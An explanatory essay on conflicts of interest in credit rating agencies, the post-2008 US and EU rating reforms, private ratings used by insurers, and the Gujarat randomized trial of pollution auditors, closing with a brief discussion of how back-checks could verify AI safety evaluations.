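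Deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades than the others, which suggests that the analysts were not acting on reassuring information the model had missed. Separately, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's own default standard for AA. Allowing for both departures from the agency's rules, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The 2009 draft put the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion.

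This is strong evidence that discretion made the ratings worse, though it comes from one agency and doesn't show what the analysts were thinking. The SEC searched more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared the department that issued new ratings, and so brought in the fees, with the department that monitored existing ones. The first department made more favorable assumptions about the same CDOs, and CDOs with more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Neither changes in the pool nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference in assumptions. Since both departments belonged to one agency and could draw on much the same knowledge,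 their different incentives are the most likely explanation.

The evidence that big customers got better treatment is less direct. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that mortgage securities from large issuers paid higher initial yields than similar ones from small issuers during the boom of 2004 to 2006, and later fell further in price. Agencies may have been more lenient with large issuers because a bank that brings in dozens of deals a year can threaten to take them elsewhere. But large issuers may also have sold loans that were worse in ways the agencies missed. The higher yields show that some investors suspected a problem and asked for compensation, though not nearly enough.

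Discretion may still affect newer products. Griffin and Nickerson (2020), in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, studied CLOs, which are CDOs made of corporate loans. Between March and August 2020, S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the underlying loans but only 2% of the tranches by value. Tranches are designed to withstand some deterioration in the loans, but Griffin and Nickerson found no sign that the CLOs had built up extra protection beforehand.

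### Ratings shopping

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that shops for ratings among honest agencies. If the product is simple, the agencies mostly agree and the issuer gains little by choosing among them. As products become more complex, honest estimates spread further apart, so the highest one is further above the truth. Investors who know that issuers pick the highest rating can discount it, but those who take it at face value will overpay, which gives issuers a reason to make their products more complex.

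The evidence that issuers of mortgage CDOs shopped for ratings by hiding bad ones is mixed. If this had been the main problem, AAA tranches rated by only one agency should have performed worst, because a missing second rating might have been a bad one. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. They also found that an agency tended to adjust its rating upward when a rival's assumptions were more lenient. The agencies seem to have competed to give issuers the ratings they wanted, so issuers had less need to hide bad ones.

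Issuers could also do much of their shopping before any agency issued a rating. As Griffin and Tang describe it, the agencies gave away their rating software, so a bank could test a deal and change the tranches until enough of it passed. The sale often depended on a particular grade, and if an agency wouldn't agree to it, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. A comparison of published ratings would show little of this. The free software also let banks design deals around a model's weaknesses, which made the grade less informative even when the agency followed its model exactly.

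### Why reputation did not prevent it

The agencies had long answered worries about conflicts of interest by pointing to their reputations. The argument has five premises:

1. Issuers pay for ratings only because investors trust them.
2. If an agency inflates its ratings, investors will find out.
3. Once they find out, they will stop trusting the agency and issuers will stop paying it.
4. The future income that the agency would lose is worth more than the extra fees it could earn by inflating.
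5. The people who decide the ratings care about that future income.

Honesty is more profitable if all five are true, but each was doubtful for mortgage securities. The first was only partly true because regulations required some investors to use ratings whether or not they trusted them. The second depended on defaults, which were few while house prices were rising. The third was doubtful because investors couldn't easily punish one agency by switching to another when all three major agencies had made the same mistakes. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* reports that the big three could still charge high prices in 2010, as Warren Buffett complained.

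Mark Froeba, a former Moody's executive, gave evidence against the fifth premise. Froeba (2010) told the commission that analysts had once worried about damaging the firm's reputation by missing something, but later saw colleagues lose their jobs for describing risks accurately. Analysts who expect to be fired soon for honest ratings have little reason to protect the firm's long-term income. Froeba also repeated a *Wall Street Journal* account of a manager who quadrupled Moody's share of the mortgage market after replacing nearly all the group's analysts. His testimony is one former employee's account, and partly second-hand, but it fits the gap that Griffin and Tang found between the two departments.

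The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agency can earn $10 million by inflating a rating, with a 5% chance that investors find out and the agency loses all its future business. Honesty is more profitable only if that business is worth more than $200 million. In a boom, when the chance of exposure might be 1%, the business would have to be worth more than $1 billion.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, developed a fuller version in which investors gradually learn how honest an agency is. They found that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. An agency that loses its reputation risks both kinds of income, but only the fees from complex products give it a reason to inflate ratings. When those fees are its main income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it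 always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation makes inflating ratings more profitable because investors believe the ratings, and a few unexplained failures won't immediately change their minds.

Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured products, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that the three rating agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

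Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled a market in which some investors take ratings at face value and issuers buy only the ratings they like. Agencies in the model inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting and when failures are unlikely to expose the agencies, as is typical in a boom. Competition can make the problem worse, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating.

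Both papers appeared after the crash, so fitting it isn't much of a test of their models. The best independent evidence that investors trusted the ratings is that yields on new CDOs did not reflect the more optimistic assumptions that Griffin and Tang found. Results from He and colleagues show that investors weren't completely naive, but the models require only that some were.

### The right order at the wrong level

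The agencies' best defence is that their grades ranked mortgage securities in roughly the right order. Nicolas Weill, Moody's chief credit officer for structured finance, told the commission that a rating is "a probabilistic rank ordering" (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). The ten-year default record that Mandel cites in the agencies' defence shows that they did fairly well by that definition. Downgrades also exaggerate the eventual losses. Ospina and Uhlig found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that AAA-rated mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Their study doesn't cover the CDOs built from lower tranches, where losses were far heavier.

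Ratings can rank securities correctly and still badly misstate their risk. Suppose investors expect one in 1,000 AAA securities to fail, one in 100 rated A and one in 20 rated BBB. If one in ten, one in three and nine in ten fail instead, the ranking is still correct, but AAA securities have failed 100 times as often as expected. People who bought AAA securities wanted something that would almost never fail, so a correct ranking was of little use to them.

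The ratings also ranked risk correctly only among mortgage securities. Many AAA mortgage CDOs were much riskier than A-rated corporate bonds, though a pension fund could reasonably assume the opposite because the agencies used one scale for everything. Holding many senior tranches also protected investors less than they thought, because these tranches tend to fail together in a severe downturn, when enough loans default to cause losses on them.

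Errors that a patient investor could have survived were fatal to firms that had borrowed heavily. By one measure the commission cites, some investment banks had only $1 of their own money for every $40 of assets, so a 2.5% fall in asset values would wipe them out. Much of the borrowing came due every night. When lenders lost confidence in AAA securities, these firms had to sell at whatever price they could get, regardless of what the mortgages would eventually repay. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told the commission that many regulators, including her own agency, had assumed AAA securities would always be easy to sell. Citigroup's chief executive testified that he would not have found it remarkable for the bank to hold $40 billion of mortgage debt with such high ratings.

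## The rules imposed on credit rating agencies after 2008

Before 2008, an American company selling bonds often needed a rating whether or not investors believed it. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to help set brokerage firms' capital requirements, and counted only those from agencies it recognised, which it called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). Other regulators copied the term into rules for money market funds, banks and insurers. The SEC recognised so few newcomers that, after a series of mergers, only Moody's, S&P and Fitch were left at the start of 2003. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls such a rating a "regulatory license", because the issuer is partly buying permission to sell to regulated investors.

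Kisgen and Strahan estimated the value of the license in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). The SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, in February 2003. Borrowing costs then fell by about 0.39 percentage points, relative to other companies, for companies whose existing DBRS rating was one notch higher than their ratings from rival agencies. DBRS's ratings of these companies were already public, so its new legal status is the most likely explanation.

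The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, was meant to end this guaranteed demand. It became law in July 2010, and its Section 939A required every federal agency to replace references to ratings in its rules with some other standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators switched to formulas, one of which sets the capital a bank must hold against a securitisation tranche based on the size of the tranches below it and the share of the loans that are in trouble. The SEC removed ratings from its requirements for money market funds in 2015.

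Regulators and investors continued to rely on ratings after federal agencies removed the references from their rules. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency programmes to buy corporate bonds in spring 2020, it required an investment-grade rating from a major agency. Many private funds also still use ratings in their own investment rules. The largest gap is in insurance, because Section 939A applies only to federal agencies and the states regulate insurers. An insurer's capital requirement can therefore still depend on a credit rating.

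### What else the United States changed

To correct the weak oversight before the crisis, Dodd-Frank gave the SEC an Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in 2012 and examines every registered agency once a year. For years the office's public reports described faults at "larger" or "smaller" agencies without naming them, so investors could not tell which ones to avoid. The office can check whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages its conflicts of interest, but the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or methods. The SEC can still punish an agency that misdescribes its methods. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC $58 million over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities and to stop rating one common type of these securities for a year.

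Agencies must publish performance statistics in a common format, showing how many ratings in each grade changed, ended in default or were discontinued over one, three and ten years. They must also release individual rating histories, usually after a delay of one year if the issuer paid for the rating and two years if it didn't. These rules make it harder for an agency to choose a flattering definition of default or leave out ratings it withdrew. Default rates still aren't directly comparable between agencies, because the agencies rate different borrowers.

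Rule 17g-5 addressed ratings shopping for structured products such as mortgage securities. Previously, only the agency the issuer hired saw the loan details, so rivals could not easily challenge a generous rating. Since 2010, issuers have had to post whatever they give the hired agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can read it. An agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them. Very few unsolicited ratings followed, because rating a complex deal takes weeks of work, nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, and a harsh one may annoy a future customer.

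The attempt to make agencies liable for their ratings failed within days. Under US securities law, an expert whose opinion appears in a bond's registration documents must consent to being named and can be sued if the opinion is misleading. Section 939G repealed an SEC rule that had exempted the recognised agencies. The agencies then refused to consent, so issuers could not include their ratings in the documents, even though another SEC rule required them to do so for many asset-backed securities.

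Ford Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, asked the SEC for help. On 22 July 2010, the day after Dodd-Frank became law, SEC staff sent it a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement, saying that issuers could leave the ratings out for six months. That November the staff extended the promise indefinitely. Investors still demanded ratings and agencies still supplied them, but outside the document, where including them would have made the agencies liable. Congress had probably given the agencies this power unintentionally, because it could not make them consent to the use of ratings that the market still needed.

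The most ambitious proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency first rated each of their structured products. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that a board with an investor majority, supervised by the SEC, choose the agency instead. The board could assign agencies at random or give more work to those with better records. Issuers would still pay for the ratings and could buy more from any agency they chose. The Senate passed the proposal as an amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010.

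The plan became section 939F of the final Act, which ordered the SEC to study the problem and then set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held the public discussion it recommended in May 2013, but never adopted a system. Random assignment gives careless agencies as much work as careful ones, and assignment by performance requires years of data on defaults. A board's choice could also look like an official endorsement. These problems are reasons to design the system carefully or try it on a small part of the market first, but weaker reasons to keep letting issuers choose.

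### The European rules

The European Union had almost no binding rules for rating agencies before the crisis. Regulation 1060/2009 required agencies to register, barred them from advising the companies they rate, and made analysts rotate between clients. National authorities registered agencies at first, and in 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over as the single supervisor. ESMA can fine an agency or withdraw its registration but, like the SEC, can't tell an agency what rating to give. Since July 2026 it has also supervised firms that sell ESG ratings.

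Regulation 462/2013 went further by restricting ownership. An investor with 5% or more of one agency generally can't own 5% or more of another, and an agency can't issue a new rating of a company if the same shareholder owns at least 10% of both. ESMA enforced the ownership rules in 2021, when it fined several Moody's companies a total of €3.7 million for failings that included rating businesses in which a large Moody's shareholder had a stake.

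The requirement to rotate agencies had less effect. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that issuers change agencies every few years for nearly all ratings they pay for, but the final law limits this to re-securitisations, which are securities made from tranches of other securities. An issuer can use the same agency to rate these for up to four years, then has to wait before using it again. By 2013 few investors wanted re-securitisations, and in 2019 the EU banned most new ones, so the rule now applies to almost no ratings.

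The same regulation lets investors sue an agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating they reasonably relied on. National law decides what counts as gross negligence, and an outsider has to produce detailed evidence of what happened inside the agency. The provision has led to few lawsuits. ESMA's public database, the European Rating Platform, has been more successful. Since 2016 it has let anyone look up ratings for free, although it leaves out those that agencies sell only to investors. The EU's rules don't cover private ratings that a client orders for its own use and keeps confidential.

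### Did ratings improve?

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate bond ratings got worse after the Act. It compared ratings by Moody's, S&P and Fitch before and after July 2010, allowing for changes in the economy and in the companies' finances. Ratings were lower after the Act, and more of them were false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings of companies that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades gave investors less information.

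They think Dodd-Frank made agencies more afraid of blame. An agency gets little public criticism for rating a sound company too low but a great deal for rating a failing one too high, so it protects itself by rating all companies more harshly. A downgrade then carries less information, because it may reflect the agency's caution rather than the company's condition. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which supports this interpretation because Becker and Milbourn's work suggests that Moody's and S&P have more reputation to protect there. Bae, Kang and Wang's doubts about that work apply here too.

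Other research makes it harder to blame the Act. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2014) found that a company with the same finances would have received a rating about three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985, so agencies were growing stricter long before Dodd-Frank. The Act also applied to all the large agencies at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and other changes after the crisis could have had the same effect. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis while investors relied on them less. If that is right, prices may have reacted less to downgrades because investors trusted the agencies less after the mortgage disaster.

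The count of false warnings is also hard to interpret. In S&P's long-run figures, only 0.56% of BB companies default within a year, so more than 99% of BB ratings would count as false warnings even if every rating were accurate. The count will also rise whenever agencies grade more strictly, whether or not their earlier grades were too generous. It is also unclear how much more liability the agencies faced once they had refused to be named as experts, although Dodd-Frank did make some other lawsuits easier to bring.

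The study gives good evidence that corporate ratings became stricter, but no evidence that the Act made them more accurate. It also does not cover structured products, where ratings had failed worst.

### Private ratings for insurers

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, sets how much capital an insurer must hold against each bond. The NAIC generally accepts a registered agency's rating, including a private-letter rating, which the agency discloses only to the client and others who need it. Insurers use private-letter ratings mostly for private credit, meaning loans and bonds that don't trade on public markets. An insurer must hold about $1.5 million against a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+, the highest speculative grade, according to The Royal Gazette's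 *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

Private ratings made up 42% of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). The same source cites an SEC figure that small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that privately rated assets make up 24% of the portfolio at Athene, owned by the investment firm Apollo, and 36% at Blackstone's Everlake.

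*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, traces part of this growth to a reform of the capital rules. Until 2021, life insurers' bonds fell into six risk categories, so an insurer held the same capital against an AAA bond as against an A− one. The NAIC replaced these with 20 finer categories to match capital more closely to risk, but this also meant that a rating even one notch higher could reduce the capital an insurer had to hold. Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew about tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Insurers that stood to lose most from the reform increased their use of private ratings more than others did. The usual explanation for private ratings, a wish to keep borrowers' information confidential, wouldn't account for that pattern.

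The paper then compares what happened to bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024.

| Grade at purchase | Annual default rate, private rating | Annual default rate, public rating |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% | 0.09% |
| Speculative grade | 0.80% | 0.87% |

Speculative-grade bonds defaulted nearly ten times as often as investment-grade bonds when publicly rated, but less than twice as often when privately rated, so the private ratings separated safe bonds from risky ones much less well. The estimates are imprecise because only 64 privately rated issues defaulted. The paper counts any bond in the NAIC's lowest category as a default.

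Bond buyers seem to have known about the problem. Privately rated bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated ones, roughly the difference between A− and BBB−. Part of that gap compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so inflated ratings can't explain all of it. But once Drexler and Polacek controlled for the interest rate, having a private rating no longer predicted default. Investors had priced in extra risk that the capital rules, which relied on the rating, did not account for.

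This is a serious problem for the idea that users should pay for ratings. An insurer that buys a private rating both uses and pays for it, but still benefits from a generous one, which lets it hold less capital and return more money to its owners. Its policyholders, who need the insurer to stay solvent, neither choose the agency nor see the rating.

The NAIC's own comparison had a similar result. For 109 securities that its staff had assessed and that later received private ratings, the private ratings were three notches higher on average. A press report reprinted by ESMA puts the difference at about three notches for smaller agencies and two for larger ones. An insurer has most reason to get a private rating when it expects a better grade than the NAIC gave, so these 109 securities probably overstate the average gap. The NAIC's assessments could also have been too harsh. After the industry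 objected, the NAIC (2025) removed the report from its website for "further editorial work", saying that readers could misconstrue it. By June 2026 it had not published a replacement.

That month Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School released *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a much larger study. According to The Royal Gazette, it found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, a gap equivalent to two or three notches. Correcting for this would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital, under 1% of their $481 billion of privately rated assets. Morningstar DBRS, one of the three main providers, called the conclusions "severely flawed" and objected that the study treats all agencies as one group. The data don't show which agency rated the assets that lost money, so readers can't use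 them to tell careful agencies from careless ones. KBRA, another of the three, also questioned the study's methods in its reply, *Private Credit*, but accepted that private ratings need scrutiny.

The main international warning came from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in an October 2025 paper on the danger of forced sales during a crisis. The bank said that ratings of US insurers' private loans might have been systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, has similarly complained about small agencies "ticking the box for compliance" (Alternative Credit Investor, 2025, *Insurers and private credit*).

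### The SEC and Egan-Jones

Much of the concern is about Egan-Jones, the same agency whose subscriber-paid ratings seem to have made S&P's more responsive. It now does a large business in private ratings. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that about 25 analysts issued more than 3,200 of them in 2025. That is nearly 130 per analyst, or one every two working days, not counting time spent updating old ones.

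Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (November 2025) reported that SEC enforcement lawyers were investigating whether Egan-Jones and some of its executives had put improper commercial pressure on its ratings. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but the SEC has since made two public decisions against the firm.

An SEC rule bars a credit rating agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. Late in 2025, an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for so many ratings that Egan-Jones expected to pass that limit. It asked for an exemption, arguing that the request was unusual and that relief would help competition. The SEC (2026) refused in March, noting that it had found in a 2022 settlement that Egan-Jones wilfully broke the same rule. Egan-Jones neither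 admitted nor denied the findings in that settlement.

The SEC had earlier exempted KBRA and a Morningstar agency while they built up their businesses. It explained that those agencies published their ratings of commercial mortgage securities, and that issuers usually hired other agencies for the same deals. Outsiders could therefore spot a rating that looked too generous. A dominant client is more dangerous when ratings are private, because outsiders can't make that check.

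The second decision was about which products Egan-Jones may rate as a registered agency. In 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed and government securities after finding that the firm had overstated its experience with them. In October 2025 Egan-Jones applied to regain it. The SEC (2026) questioned whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity", citing the results of earlier annual examinations. The Office of Credit Ratings' inspections were therefore useful, even though the public sees little of them. Egan-Jones defended its resources, but the SEC rejected the application on 12 August 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to resolve the concerns and could still rate companies, financial institutions and insurers.

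Insurance regulators have tightened their own checks more slowly. Since 2022 insurers have had to submit the agency's written reasoning for each private rating to the NAIC, and since 2024 a security without that reasoning can be treated as if it were rated CCC. In August 2024 an NAIC committee approved a power to override ratings that its staff consider too optimistic, according to Mondaq. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA reported a delay, and it was August before IR+M's *Heard in the Hallways* (2026) described the necessary technology as working. The NAIC has also proposed testing each agency's ratings before relying on them, and possibly barring agencies with persistent problems. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), its working group sent that proposal back for revision on 12 August, the day the SEC rejected Egan-Jones's application.

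## A randomised trial of who picks and pays the auditor

The reforms that followed 2008 applied to all the large rating agencies at once, so researchers had no unreformed group for comparison. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution audits that included such a group. The researchers randomly divided 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers chose the auditors and paid them from a common fund. Engineers then measured the pollution again to check which auditors had reported it truthfully.

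### The old system

In 1995 farmers sued the state government of Gujarat for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

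The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees, had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and it could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Such safeguards are common. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in many industries and found accreditation in every scheme where the audited company picks and pays a third-party auditor.

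Audits were priced so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $510) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the research team's report to 3ie. The regulator trusted the audits so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

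In Gujarat, an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency because the plants were its customers. Defenders of issuer-pays ratings argue instead that a rater's reputation keeps it honest. The researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, but this was not enough to make the system reliable.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, with the regulator's cooperation. The reformed group had 233 plants and the comparison group 240. For the reformed group, the researchers made three changes in the first year and added a fourth in the second:

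1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
3. They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit.
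4. In the second year they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked plants in both groups. Nobody had warned the comparison group's auditors that this might happen, and the results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a further survey measured pollution at 408 of the plants.

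### What the auditors reported

False reporting was clearest in the figures for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants together. Its percentages follow from the article's regression estimates.

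| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | Reformed system, auditors | Reformed system, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Auditors under the old system overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points, and the reforms cut that to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed group still reported about twice as many readings just under the limit as the back-checks found.

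Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters properly for the day, and an honest auditor would then have recorded an unusually low reading. This could account for some of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why so many readings were just below the limit, or why the gap shrank when the auditors' incentives changed.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems, which helps address the possibility that better auditors might also have joined the reformed scheme. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned it to the plant than when the plant hired it. A more direct comparison of these firms' errors, using the back-checks, found a difference in the same direction, but the result was less certain (p = 0.12).

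### Whether pollution fell

Average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% for "air and water pollutants" in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the journal article reports a fall in water pollution and no statistically significant change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction by nearly half, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

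The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had most to fear from the regulator. Accurate audits gave the other plants little reason to clean up, since plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or disconnection in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit.

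A parallel trial also suggests that information alone has limited effects. The same team raised government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations, but costly penalties hardly increased and pollution did not fall significantly. These results were preliminary and don't rule out a modest effect.

The researchers tentatively put the benefits of the audit reform at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. The benefit figure is shaky because it is based on the rates that China and Colombia charged polluters, and because more than 60% of it comes from a reduction in airborne particles, even though air pollutants as a group did not fall significantly.

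### Which change made the difference

The trial is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed. Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, which were random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Raji and colleagues credit the whole improvement to one part, payment from a common pool of government-distributed money, but the trial's researchers had raised the money themselves. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites the trial for a safer claim, that the prospect of repeat business threatens an auditor's independence.

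There are some clues about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution levels in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed that year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system became more accurate at a plant after a back-check there, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again.

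The higher fee probably wouldn't have worked alone. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them up to 26,000 more. Without checks, many could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a plant still chooses its auditor, lenient auditors win repeat business even when the fee comes from a pool. If a regulator assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, a plant can offer a bribe. Assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The unadopted plan to assign raters to structured products would have changed who chose the rater, but the issuer would still have paid. A bond rater's work also can't be back-checked within ten days.

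The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The trial also tested small private audit firms, and the researchers expected less misreporting at the largest plants, where the auditors are mostly engineering colleges and similar institutions with less need to win business.

### What Gujarat did with the result

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission because a court order had created the audit scheme. They began using the new system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed fee.

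J-PAL's press release on the change, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that auditors' work would also be double-checked. 3ie found that by 2019 the on-site back-checks had still not started, and officials were examining the paperwork instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. Money, staff shortages and the influence of existing auditors may all have contributed. The omission is serious because back-checks were probably part of what kept auditors honest, and without them the state can't tell whether its reformed audits are still accurate.

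Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but had not adopted one by 2019. National rules introduced in 2025 assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors with financial or family ties to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines, as Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, suggests that regulators review a random subset of audits, which would restore something like the missing back-checks.

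The researchers' later work in India tested different remedies. In Surat, they studied a market in pollution permits that relied on continuous readings from instruments in the chimneys instead of occasional visits by auditors. Participating plants emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the ordinary rules. In Maharashtra, they worked on a public scheme that rates plants from one to five stars using government tests. Pilot results suggest that a rated plant is more likely to receive a legal notice from the regulator, so publishing ratings may put pressure on the regulator as well as the plants.

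### Back-checking an AI safety test

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme would have a second team repeat a random share of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator reported that 4% of 1,000 attacks succeeded, the second team might run 200 attacks of the same kind. If the reported rate were right, about 2 to 14 of these would usually succeed. A result of 24 would need an explanation. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same rules for counting a success, or the results could differ even if both teams were honest.

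This would catch invented or careless results, but it wouldn't show that the test measured safety. In Gujarat, the law limited the concentration of a pollutant, which an instrument could measure directly, whereas an attack success rate is usually a stand-in for some harm outside the test.

The original tester and the back-checker are also likely to make the same mistakes if they use one model to judge answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits is likely to share its blind spots. If the tester and back-checker each miss 10% of dangerous answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% will get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Using human judges for part of the back-check, or a model from another developer, should reduce the overlap.

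Random assignment would be harder to copy than back-checks because few people can test the most advanced AI models, whereas more audit firms wanted to join the Gujarat trial than it needed. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI developers do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor, with public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Evaluators may also need longer assignments than pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues make this point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books.

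Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with an oversight board to discipline those who break the rules. They also recommend giving auditors access through a controlled interface that protects the developer's secrets, as the US standards agency NIST does when it tests face recognition software. A back-checker using such an interface would still need proof that the model behind it was the one customers use.

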